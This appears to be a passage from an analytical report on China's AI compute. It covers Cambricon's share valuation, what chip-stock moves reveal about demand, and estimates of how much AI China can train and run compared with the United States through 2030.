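4. Profit must therefore grow 7.7-fold, or 51 percent a year.

The table shows the yearly profit growth required under other assumptions.

| Ratio after five years | 8% required return | 10% required return | 15% required return |
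|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 64% | 67% | 74% |
| 25 | 48% | 51% | 57% |
| 40 | 35% | 37% | 43% |

So far Cambricon has grown much faster than that. Its profit for the first nine months of 2026 rose 131 percent to 3.715 billion yuan, according to 每日经济新闻's *寒武纪：前三季度净利润同比增长131.49%* (2026). But growth has slowed within the year. 曹 reported for the technology site 天极网 that third-quarter profit was only 8 percent higher than in the second quarter. That pace equals about 37 percent a year, though a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

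On the afternoon of 27 November, Cambricon traded at 1,093.91 yuan a share and was worth 687.3 billion yuan, according to 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪股价重回1000元以上*. Analysts expected profit of 9.04 yuan a share for 2026, up from 3.31 in 2025, according to *Ausblick* (2026), a preview of the third-quarter results on finanzen.net. The price was therefore 121 times expected 2026 profit, almost the same ratio as in January, although the year was nearly over by November. If profit rises by half in 2027, the November price is about 81 times that year's profit, and the growth required over the following five years falls to 39 percent a year.

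Analysts' forecast that Cambricon will earn 9.04 yuan a share in 2026 already looks too high. Third-quarter profit was 2.23 yuan a share, according to finanzen.at's *Cambricon Technologies A zog Bilanz zum jüngsten Jahresviertel* (2026), below the average of 2.45 expected by the two analysts in the preview. To meet the full-year forecast, Cambricon would have to earn 40 percent more in the fourth quarter than in the third. If it only repeats its third-quarter profit, the price-to-earnings ratio would be 134.

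The company's market value has swung widely relative to these profits. It passed 1 trillion yuan in early July, according to 曾's commentary *从8年累亏54.17亿到一季度净赚超10亿，85后教授把国产AI巨头寒武纪干到万亿市值* (2026), and fell below 500 billion on 3 November, according to 东方财富网's *寒武纪跌超8% 市值跌破五千亿* (2026). The table uses the analysts' forecast throughout, with a 10 percent required return and a final ratio of 25.

| Date in 2026 | Market value (yuan) | Ratio to expected 2026 profit | Profit growth required |
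|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | About 1 trillion | 176 | 63% a year |
| 3 November | About 500 billion | 88 | 41% a year |
| 27 November | 687 billion | 121 | 51% a year |

Cambricon's value halved between July and November, a period in which it reported the highest quarterly profit in its history. Investors may have cut their growth forecast from 63 to 41 percent a year, or they may have kept the forecast and lowered the final ratio they expected from 25 to 12.5, which would produce the same price.

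Cambricon's targets imply faster growth than in these examples. It aims for revenue of at least 100 billion yuan over 2026 to 2028, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026), and at least 13.5 billion of that in 2026, according to 曹. If 2026 revenue only meets its target, revenue must more than double in each of the next two years. At the current profit margin of 39 percent, the company's November market value would be about 30 times its 2028 profit. The 2026 target is a condition of a share plan for staff. Meeting the later targets depends on SMIC and memory suppliers as much as on customers.

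The government's plans imply much less growth. Chip sales depend on how much computing capacity operators add each year, and the 2030 target requires average annual net additions only about 10 percent larger than those in the year to September 2026. For Cambricon's profit to grow 7.7-fold, the company would have to take customers from Nvidia and Huawei, earn more on each chip, sell many replacements for old chips or benefit from a buildout far larger than the official one.

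### Isolating the effect of news

An event study estimates how much one piece of news moved a share. The analyst uses earlier data to work out how the share normally moves with the market, and subtracts that from what happened:

Abnormal return = share's return − (a + b × market's return)

Here b is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and a is its usual drift. The result depends heavily on b. On 27 November the STAR 50 gained about 15 percent, 11 percentage points more than the Shanghai Composite's 3.7 percent. But from June to October the STAR 50 had fallen three times as far as the Composite. With b at 3, the market's rise would account for about 11 points of the STAR 50's gain and leave only 4 unexplained.

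Chip shares rose across Asia on Monday 30 November, so Chinese policy can explain only part of the gain in Shanghai. The STAR 50 rose 5.63 percent, well ahead of the Shanghai Composite, but Seoul rose 6.21 percent and Taiwan 4.61 percent, according to 联合早报's *亚太晶片股大涨难挡 海指高开低走跌0.13%* (2026). An analyst at FSM Global told the newspaper that the rebound came mainly from a greater appetite for risk and from bargain hunting, and that doubts about the returns on AI investment remained.

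The effect of news about a single company is usually easier to isolate, but other events can still interfere. Shares in the AI developer Zhipu rose 37 percent in Hong Kong on 21 July after it completed a 1 GW data centre using only domestic chips, according to *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026). A broad index almost never moves that much in a day. But Zhipu had also bought a software company, and its shares had fallen more than 40 percent the previous week. Even after the rise, they were at least 18 percent below their earlier price. The data centre, the acquisition and a rebound from the sell-off could each have contributed to the rise.

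#### A state spending plan

Only the unexpected part of a plan should move share prices. Investors who had read about the draft data centre plan in June 2026 learned less from the official targets in September. Even a large plan can add little to one company's value. Suppose the news convinces investors that buyers will spend an extra 100 billion yuan a year on accelerators for five years, with 80 percent going to domestic chips. If Cambricon wins a tenth of those domestic sales at its current margin, it earns about 3.1 billion yuan more a year. At a 10 percent required return, the extra profit over five years is worth about 12 billion yuan today, or less than 2 percent of the company's value in late November.

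If Cambricon's shares rose 10 percent on such news, investors would have to expect the extra spending to last much longer than five years. They might also see the plan as a sign that the government will protect the industry, which would lower the return they require.

#### An export restriction

The US rule on remote access shows why a rise in chip shares need not mean more computing. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says Chinese companies could get a quarter of their AI computing from data centres abroad by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

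Suppose Chinese companies use 100 units of computing. They rent 25 abroad, get 35 from foreign chips at home and 40 from domestic chips. The rule then ends the foreign rentals, and domestic chipmakers supply 10 more units. Computing from domestic chips rises by a quarter, to 50 units, and the chipmakers' shares should rise too, even though total computing falls from 100 units to 85.

A rise in domestic chip stocks after an export restriction is evidence that investors expect domestic chips to replace Nvidia's. Because Huawei and its rivals cannot meet existing orders, some of the expected gain may come from higher chip prices rather than from selling more chips. The BIS rule on remote access can also remove computing that Chinese companies already use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can cover chips already installed in a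 foreign data centre if the centre starts providing the restricted access.

If investors expect more computing overall, shares of AI developers and cloud companies should rise along with those of chipmakers. Chipmakers should also gain if investors expect domestic chips to replace scarce foreign ones, but their customers' shares should then fall. The leading Chinese developers have said they will move faster to chips from Huawei and Alibaba, according to an Orient Securities report cited by Yicai Global. Huawei is unlisted and chips are a small part of Alibaba's business, so chip indices would not directly reflect much of that shift.

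The rule's timing complicates an event study. BIS released it on 16 November, but National Law Review calls it "long-awaited", so investors had probably priced in some of its effect before then. A study that started on 27 November, when the rally began, would mostly measure the reaction to the State Council's promise of support.

#### A strong Chinese model

A strong new model can raise demand for chips by attracting users, or reduce it by needing less computing per token. If the model runs well on domestic hardware, it can also shift orders from Nvidia to Chinese chipmakers without changing the total. Investors often anticipate a release. Yu reported that in January 2026 they were already treating DeepSeek's next model as a possible reason for shares to rise. The share-price reaction on release day would therefore show only how far the model differed from their expectations.

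On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its models on Huawei's chips, which was good news for domestic hardware. But the STAR 50 index fell about 3.5 percent that day, after two days of large gains.

### How well mainland prices predict profits

A share price is a poor guide to demand if it does not even predict the company's profit. Mainland markets had a reputation as a casino, which Carpenter, Lu and Whitelaw (2021), in *The real value of China's stock market*, tested with data on non-financial companies from 1995 to 2016. Their sample grew from 312 companies to 2,904. For each year they ran this regression across companies:

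Future profit/assets = a + b × log(market value/assets) + c × current profit/assets + industry effects

Future profit is the profit three or five years later, and both profit figures are divided by the company's assets at the start. Multiplying b by the standard deviation of the valuation measure gives how much more profit, as a share of those assets, a company later earned if investors had valued it one standard deviation higher. The table shows the results for profit three years ahead.

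| Year of the share price | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| 2005 | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| 2008 | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| 2011 | 3.1% | 4.1% |

From 2004 on, Chinese share prices predicted company profits roughly as well as American ones did. In 10 of 14 comparisons over three and five years, American prices were not significantly better predictors, even by a lenient test. Reforms that made more shares tradable may have helped. After 2008, however, prices predicted profits less well for companies with more state ownership, which Carpenter and colleagues attribute to unpredictable government stimulus. Private chipmakers' profits may now be hard to predict for a similar reason, since their sales depend partly on state purchases and import approvals.

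*Earnings Management and Price Informativeness*, a preliminary draft by He, Jiang and Xiong (2024), challenges that interpretation. They extended the data to 2022 and grouped companies into 50 portfolios by size and valuation. High valuations still predicted higher reported profits, but not higher payouts to shareholders, and the extra profit tended to reverse after several years. In the United States, high valuations also predicted higher payouts.

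They attribute this to managers of highly valued companies inflating reported profits to meet investors' expectations. Until the delisting rules changed in 2020, managers could easily do this with one-off gains such as subsidies and asset sales. He and colleagues found that companies with larger one-off gains had lower share returns over the following quarters. They concede that growing companies may pay out less because they reinvest more. The reversal also weakens when they compare companies within the same year, as Carpenter and colleagues did, so the original finding may still be partly right.

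Cambricon's accounts show little sign of this problem. One-off gains made up 191 million yuan, or about 5 percent, of its nine-month profit, according to 曹. Its weak cash flow deserves more attention.

Both studies are of limited use here because the first study's data end four years before Cambricon listed and the second study excludes the STAR Market and ChiNext. They also test whether investors can tell which companies will earn more than others. Investors could correctly rank Cambricon above an ordinary electronics company and still pay far too much for both, so neither study supports reading the level of a chip index as a forecast of the industry's profits.

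### Borrowed money, scarce shares and state buyers

Individual investors account for most trading on the mainland. Many find it hard to judge a chipmaker's accounts, so trends and official signals influence them more. The number of Cambricon shareholders rose 24 percent to 72,004 in the third quarter of 2026, as its share price fell sharply. This suggests small investors were buying during the fall, though the count does not separate them from institutions.

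Margin lending, in which brokers lend investors money to buy shares, makes price moves larger. An investor who puts up 100 yuan and borrows another 100 can buy shares worth 200. If the price falls 30 percent, the shares are worth 140 yuan and the investor's stake falls to 40. The broker may then demand more money or sell the shares, and such sales push the price down further. Beijing tightened margin lending rules during the January rally, Yu reported, and relaxed them before the November rebound, according to *China stocks surge most in two years* (Zhen and Wee, 2026). Either change can move share prices without any news about computing.

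A shortage of tradable shares can also keep prices high. Moore Threads shares worth 56.7 billion yuan at late-November prices become tradable on 7 December, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸A股將迎解禁高峰 市值衝2.36兆元*. Another 4.3 billion yuan of MetaX shares follow later in the month. If prices fall around those dates without bad news about orders, scarcity was probably supporting them. Some investors may sell earlier because the dates are public.

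The government has several ways to support the market. On 27 November the State Council called on Central Huijin, a state investment company, to act more like a stabilisation fund and provide enough liquidity, Xinhua reported. It also wants insurers and pension funds to invest more. According to Zhen and Wee, regulators were preparing to restrict share sales by controlling shareholders, which would reduce the supply of shares. Fakti.bg's *The Head of 'China's Nvidia' Gets $5.7 Billion Richer* gives a third-hand account of a *Financial Times* report that regulators had also advised banks in early November to limit share offerings temporarily.

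Investors treated the State Council's promise as insurance. A strategist at Everbright Securities told Zhen and Wee that the "national team" of state investors would step in if things went badly wrong. Such insurance lowers the return investors require, so share prices can rise even if expected chip sales don't change. An index of chip shares gained a record 19 percent that day.

State purchases may also reach individual chipmakers through index funds. 曹 reports that one large STAR 50 fund more than doubled its stake in Cambricon during the third quarter, from 4.05 million to 8.96 million shares. The fund bought the shares because it received new money from investors, but the figures do not show who those investors were.

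### Better signs of demand

Orders are closer to actual demand than share prices are, although they need to be checked for duplicates. ByteDance ordered about 200,000 of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 chips in advance, according to a Caixin report cited by Peddie. But one customer, which Chinese media identify as ByteDance, supplied about 80 percent of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025. If that is still true, Cambricon's share price depends heavily on one company's plans and is a poor measure of national demand.

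Prepayments are harder to fake than orders, but the word has two meanings in accounts. Advance payments from customers to a chipmaker are a sign of firm demand. If the chipmaker pays its own suppliers in advance, that shows that managers expect demand, or that suppliers are scarce enough to insist on early payment. 曹 reports an increase in this second kind of prepayment at Cambricon.

Inventories have grown quickly at both of the main listed chip designers. Cambricon held 11.66 billion yuan of inventory at the end of September, more than its revenue for the first nine months. Hygon's inventories rose 39 percent in nine months to 8.9 billion yuan, and its operating cash flow went from 2.25 billion yuan to minus 2.4 billion, according to City News Service's *Hygon Posts 38% Surge in Q3 Profit on Domestic Chip Demand*. Hygon attributes this to securing supplies for expected demand, which is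 plausible when memory is scarce. If inventories keep growing while sales slow, unsold chips become the more likely explanation. A breakdown of inventories into wafers, memory and finished chips would help distinguish the two explanations.

Unlike share prices, analysts' profit forecasts do not depend on the return investors require, so changes in them are less ambiguous evidence of expected demand. If forecasts stay flat while prices rise, investors are paying more for the same expected profit. Analysts may well lower their next forecasts for Cambricon. Those in the October preview expected 2026 revenue of 17.05 billion yuan, which the company would reach only if its fourth-quarter revenue were more than twice its third-quarter revenue.

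Rental prices measure demand for computing itself, provided they are for the same chip and type of contract. A national average would hide the gap between scarce high-end cards and small centres. DeepSeek has now published figures for what its cards earn. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that at peak time on 1 December, each of its Huawei 950DT cards produced output worth about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, compared with 318 yuan for a rival card that industry observers take to be Nvidia's B200. Average earnings must be lower, because the cards are less busy at other hours. If earnings per card stayed high as DeepSeek added cards, that would be strong evidence that users want the extra computing.

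### What a forecaster may infer from an index

If a chip index rises for months and gains more than both the mainland market and foreign chip shares, that is modest evidence that investors expect higher profits for Chinese chipmakers. A forecaster might start with a 50 percent chance that these companies' sales will grow by more than half next year. If such a rise is 1.5 times as likely before a year of strong growth as before a weaker one, the chance increases to 60 percent. The factor of 1.5 is a judgement, and it should be close to 1 for a jump that follows a promise of state buying.

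The index alone is not a reason to raise a forecast of China's total computing capacity. After an export restriction, a forecaster should raise the expected share of domestic chips and consider lowering the total, at least until chipmakers can replace the computing capacity Chinese companies have lost.

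## How much AI can China train and run on this capacity?

China's accelerators could probably handle all of the country's current AI traffic. Its largest clusters could also train a model with several times the computing used for Kimi K3, one of the leading Chinese models of 2026. But the United States has about seven times as much AI computing, and the gap between the two countries' largest sites is even wider. The national total of 2,592 EFLOPS is a poor measure of training capacity, because one run can use only the chips that one developer controls in one cluster.

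### What a single training run can use

Accelerators exchange results at every step of a training run, so they need very fast links. In practice, they have to be at one site, because training over long distances has worked only in small tests.

The chips in a large training run also need to be of the same kind, since Chinese brands are largely incompatible. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) notes that developers can still use the smaller brands' chips to test ideas, adapt finished models and serve users, which leaves the large Huawei clusters free for the main run.

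Finally, one developer has to control the chips for months. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. At 0.5 to 0.8 PFLOPS each, they provide 8 to 13 EFLOPS, or at most half a percent of the national total. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, but the example shows how small a share of the total a single developer can have.

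### A training example

Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 800 trillion calculations a second. They run at 30 percent of that speed for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

100,000 × (8 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × 7,776,000 = 1.9 × 10²⁶ calculations

The speed is about right for Huawei's 910C at 16-bit precision. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts 650,000 of these chips as about 499,000 H100 equivalents, so each is worth 0.77 of an H100, or roughly 770 trillion calculations a second. The newer 950DT reaches only about 500 trillion at 16 bits, but 1,030 trillion at 8 bits.

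A site of this size already exists. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, near Hohhot, can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ calculations a second at 8 bits. Chips usually run half as fast at 16 bits, which would give Horinger the same peak speed as the cluster in the example. The site more than quadrupled in size between March and August 2026 and is now equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 3 percent of the official national capacity. But it has several buildings and two generations of chips, so a developer might not be able to use all of it for one run. DeepSeek's planned purchase of 160,000 950DTs would provide about the same peak speed.

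The 30 percent efficiency comes from Huawei's own report on training its Pangu Ultra model with about 6,000 accelerators, and a cluster of 100,000 would probably be less efficient. The figure also excludes time lost to failures and restarts. Cunningham assumes that large Chinese clusters make progress on training only 40 to 75 percent of the time.

| Change to the example | Calculations in 90 days |
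|---|---|
| None | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| The cluster makes progress 40–75% of the time | 0.7–1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 950DT chips at 16 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 950DT chips at 8 bits, with the same efficiency | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

Cunningham estimates that the developer Moonshot used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations for the initial training of Kimi K3. The estimate is rough because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used. The example would provide almost eight times as many calculations, or three to six times as many after allowing for lost time.

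American developers rarely publish comparable figures for their newest models. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, was about 5 × 10²⁶, more than twice the result of the example. The newest American models may well have used more. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶, and many people still treat that number as the mark of a leading model. That threshold is out of date, since K3 performed well with a quarter as much.

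Developers also have to test designs and train smaller versions before the final run, and they refine the finished model afterwards. If the final run takes a fifth of the total, as Cunningham suggests it might, the whole programme would occupy the example's 100,000 accelerators for 450 days.

### An inference example

A model performs about two calculations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter that it uses for that token. Many recent models activate only a small part of themselves at a time. Suppose that all 140 trillion of China's daily tokens in March 2026 went through a model with 40 billion active parameters:

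1. Each token needs 80 billion calculations (2 × 40 billion).
2. A day's tokens need 1.12 × 10²⁵ calculations.
3. Spread over 86,400 seconds, that is 1.3 × 10²⁰ a second, or 130 EFLOPS.
4. If the chips run at 30 percent of their peak speed, the work takes about 430 EFLOPS of capacity. At 10 percent it takes about 1,300.

The result is 17 to 50 percent of the September capacity. One day of this traffic takes slightly more computation than Cunningham's estimate for the initial training of LongCat-2.0, Meituan's 1.6-trillion-parameter model.

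The formula leaves out factors that could greatly change the answer. It ignores the extra computation needed to relate each token to a long prompt, and the savings when a server reuses stored work on text it has already processed. Real traffic goes through models of many sizes and has peaks that require spare machines. The token count may also omit image processing and the recommendation systems that use much of the capacity at companies such as ByteDance.

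The largest omission from EFLOPS figures is memory, which often limits inference more than calculation does. Worldwide, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. EFLOPS figures do not capture most of that difference.

Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Huawei accelerators could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran DeepSeek's small V4 Flash model, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with the larger V4 Pro. At those rates, China would need 130,000 to 200,000 such chips to process 140 trillion tokens a day with the small model, and 470,000 to 720,000 with the large one. Even 720,000 chips would provide less than 600 EFLOPS, so the lower half of the range in the example looks more realistic.

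Growth in token use could change this quickly. The China Telecom Research Institute predicts that China will use 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026 and more than 35 quintillion a year by 2030 (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). The 2026 figure averages 274 trillion tokens a day, twice the March level, and processing them would take 850 EFLOPS at 30 percent efficiency.

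The 2030 figure is hard to reconcile with official plans. If China meets its target of 9,800 EFLOPS and inference takes 85 percent of it, as Liu Wenqiang forecasts in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026), about 8,300 EFLOPS would be available for inference. At 30 percent efficiency and with the same 40-billion-parameter model, that is enough for 2,700 trillion tokens a day, while the institute's forecast is about 96,000 trillion. Either the average token will need about 36 times less computing by 2030, or the forecast is too high.

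Even a 15 percent share for training would come to 1,470 EFLOPS, enough for 18 clusters like the one in the training example.

### Which models use Chinese chips

Many Chinese models now run on domestic chips, but few leading ones have a documented history of training on them.

| Model | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | Meituan trained it on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, by the company's own account |
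| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | Huawei trained it on about 6,000 of its own accelerators, by its own account |
| DeepSeek V4 | Runs on Huawei chips, which reportedly also did part of the training |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Probably relied on Nvidia chips for its main training |
| Latest MiniMax and Ant Group models | Used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to a former OpenAI researcher |

Meituan's LongCat is the best evidence that Chinese chips can train a large model. Cunningham could not verify the company's account but found it consistent. Meituan said its accelerators had less than 80 gigabytes of memory each, which rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 and points to the older 910B or something similar. With those chips, the run would have taken about 33 days. Meituan also said it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model, which would be impressive for a cluster of that size. The company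 did not disclose how often machines failed or how efficiently they ran.

By Cunningham's numbers, each LongCat accelerator achieved about 70 trillion useful calculations a second. The training example assumes 240 trillion, partly because its chips are newer. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, so it does not show that domestic chips can produce a leading model.

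DeepSeek's case is less clear because training covers several stages. Reuters reported that DeepSeek trained V4 partly on Huawei chips, but neither company has said at which stage. Much of the later training consists of generating and scoring answers, which resembles inference and suits Huawei's chips better than pre-training does. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei accelerators could handle its current traffic and much of this later training. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

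The claims about Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from selling to China, are weaker evidence. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, posted on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used them. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that others have accused Moonshot of training partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand, and that China's embassy called the accusation entirely unfounded. A developer could have rented such chips legally, so their use would not by itself prove smuggling.

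Developers have good reasons to prefer Nvidia chips for training. Cunningham estimates that a GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, does the inference work of about three 950DTs but the training work of eight to ten. Epoch AI says software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers have begun using Chinese chips to train models as well as to run popular ones. According to Yicai Global, the brokerage Orient Securities still considers training a major challenge for domestic chips, even though developers have promised to adopt them faster.

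### Zhipu's 1 GW centre

Zhipu's reported data centre would greatly change this assessment if it were filled with chips. Chang reported in July 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had built a 1 GW centre with only Chinese chips to train and run its GLM models. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and the report does not give the site, the type of chip or the number installed.

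Horinger makes a useful comparison. It has 170 MW of computing equipment, at a cost that Epoch AI puts at $6.4 billion. With similar hardware, a centre with 1 GW of equipment would have:

- the computing power of about 480,000 H100s, nearly a fifth of China's official capacity
- about 620,000 of Huawei's 910Cs
- a cost of about $38 billion

Zhipu is very unlikely to have installed 1 GW of accelerators by July. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators of all types in 2026, so Zhipu would have needed about 40 percent of a full year's output. The installation would also have cost more than the $35 billion at which investors valued its rival Moonshot that summer. The 1 GW probably refers to the site's planned power supply or to buildings that are still mostly empty.

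Even with a tenth of its chips in place, the centre could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days under the assumptions of the training example, more than four times the estimate for K3. The chips would have to be compatible and in one cluster. Zhipu also bought XCore Sigma, whose software helps models run on chips from different makers. The purchase suggests that Zhipu expects to use several brands.

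### What the shortages show

Moonshot paused new subscriptions after releasing K3 because its servers were near capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. This is stronger evidence of a shortage than a company's statement to investors, because Moonshot was turning away paying customers. But the country as a whole may still have had spare accelerators, because each copy of a model as large as K3 needs hundreds of closely linked chips with plenty of memory, which small municipal centres seldom have.

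Serving users also leaves less computing capacity for training. A developer with one large cluster has to decide each month how much of it to use for current customers and how much for the next model. K3's success therefore made it harder for Moonshot to train a successor unless the company could find more chips.

### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies have met part of the shortage by renting American chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that they could use about 1 million H100 equivalents this way, more than they had from any other source.

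| Source of computing | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The largest unknown is a cluster that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. On these estimates, rented computing made up 37 percent of the total, well above the one-quarter share that the Institute for Progress expects for the end of 2026.

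ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the network delay between China and the data centres. This objection is weak because the chips exchange data with one another inside the foreign site, and only the code, training data and results have to travel. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as a reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed out.

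These rentals were legal under US law until November 2026, even when the data centre was in the United States, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought access to restricted technology through foreign cloud services. The new US rule requires foreign operators to identify the companies that use their chips (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

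The rule allows the use of about 750 H100s without a licence. In 90 days at 30 percent efficiency, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, a fourteenth of the estimate for K3. Strict enforcement would therefore end the legal use of rented chips for training leading models. If Chinese companies lost all their foreign computing, the total in the table would fall to about 1.8 million H100 equivalents.

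That remainder is close to the official figure of 1,882 EFLOPS for March 2026, which equals about 1.9 million H100s if it counts dense 16-bit speeds. The match makes it more credible that the official series counts speeds this way, but does not prove it, because ChinaTalk's range is wide and the official total may leave out smuggled chips.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the latest broad estimate, based on customs records and domestic production data. By its count, 72 percent of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Other estimates differ mainly because they count different things.

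| Estimate | China | United States | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | About 10% | 72% | AI computing by country since 2022 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | – | Leading chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | 15% | About 75% | Known GPU clusters |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 14% | – | Chips in China plus those rented abroad |
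| Li, September 2026 | 21% | 46% | "Computing capacity", without a reported definition |

The last row comes from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who also expects China's share to reach 30 percent by 2030. His figures may include ordinary servers, which would make them a poor guide to AI capacity.

Smuggling is one of the main uncertainties. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, China would have about 50 percent more computing power than at the median, but still far less than the United States.

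The gap in spending is similar. Goldman Sachs expected the largest American technology companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts, Heffernan reports. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents in May 2026, nearly as many as ChinaTalk found in all of mainland China a month earlier.

The gap is wider for training because the United States concentrates more computing capacity in single sites. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has only 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 equals about 1.2 million H100s. Running for 90 days at the same 30 percent efficiency, Colossus 2 could perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ calculations, 14 times as many as the Chinese example.

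China's rapid growth has not clearly reduced its disadvantage. The official total grew 146 percent, or about 2.5-fold, in the year to September 2026, but Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. China's 2030 target requires growth of only 37 percent a year, so its share would rise to Wu's 30 percent only if China greatly exceeded that target or the rest of the world slowed down far more than China.

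### Why Chinese models are only months behind

The performance gap between Chinese and American AI models is surprisingly small given the sevenfold gap in computing. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

Other measures suggest a similar or smaller gap. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but the gap between open and closed models is not the same as the gap between Chinese and American ones. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 39 points (1,503 to 1,464) on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. Those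 preferences may not reflect differences in difficult technical work. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment found K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

Heffernan cites an Institute for Progress analysis that estimated the United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China for training AI, which should give it a 13-month lead. The institute put the actual lead at about 6.5 months and attributed most of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

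Epoch AI describes three ways for developers with less computing to catch up. They can improve their algorithms and data faster than their rivals, copy rivals' published or leaked methods, or use rivals' models to generate training data. Chinese developers have done well at the first. K3, for example, activates only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computing it needs.

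The American developer Anthropic puts more weight on the third. It argues that limited computing power holds back otherwise world-class Chinese developers, and that they have stayed close through large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, so its account needs independent support. The institute's analysis provides some, but the institute inferred the effect of distillation from the size of the gap, so its estimate may include gains from better algorithms.

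The lag also measures only each country's best models. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A country with few chips can gather enough to train one excellent model, but that leaves fewer for experiments, other developers and users. Moonshot's paused subscriptions fit this argument. China could therefore stay seven months behind on tests while falling further behind in how much work its models do.

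### Three paths to 2030

How much AI China can train and run by 2030 depends on how many chips it makes, how many foreign chips it can get, and how many chips a single developer can use together. The scenarios below vary all three and are illustrations, not forecasts.

| | Output stalls | Official target | Foreign chips return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip output | 2.6 million a year, as in 2026 | Grows by about 30% a year | Grows by about 30% a year |
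| Foreign access | Almost none | Very little | Six million H200s in total |
| Capacity in 2030 | 6,700 EFLOPS | 9,800 EFLOPS | 15,800 EFLOPS |
| Share in one developer's cluster | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Largest 90-day training run | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Tokens a day | 1,800 trillion | 2,700 trillion | 4,400 trillion |

All three paths assume 30 percent efficiency. The token figures also assume that inference takes 85 percent of capacity and that the average model has 40 billion active parameters. Smaller models or better software would raise the token figures.

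The first path assumes that each new chip delivers 0.5 PFLOPS and that every accelerator installed by the end of 2025 is retired. The outcome could be worse. By Epoch AI's estimates, about a third of Huawei's 2026 accelerators depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Huawei will use up the stockpile this year. If Chinese memory makers cannot replace the foreign memory in time, output could fall. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's computing output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

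The second path uses the ministry's goal as stated. The largest cluster under that goal would have 490 EFLOPS, less than half of what Colossus 2 has now.

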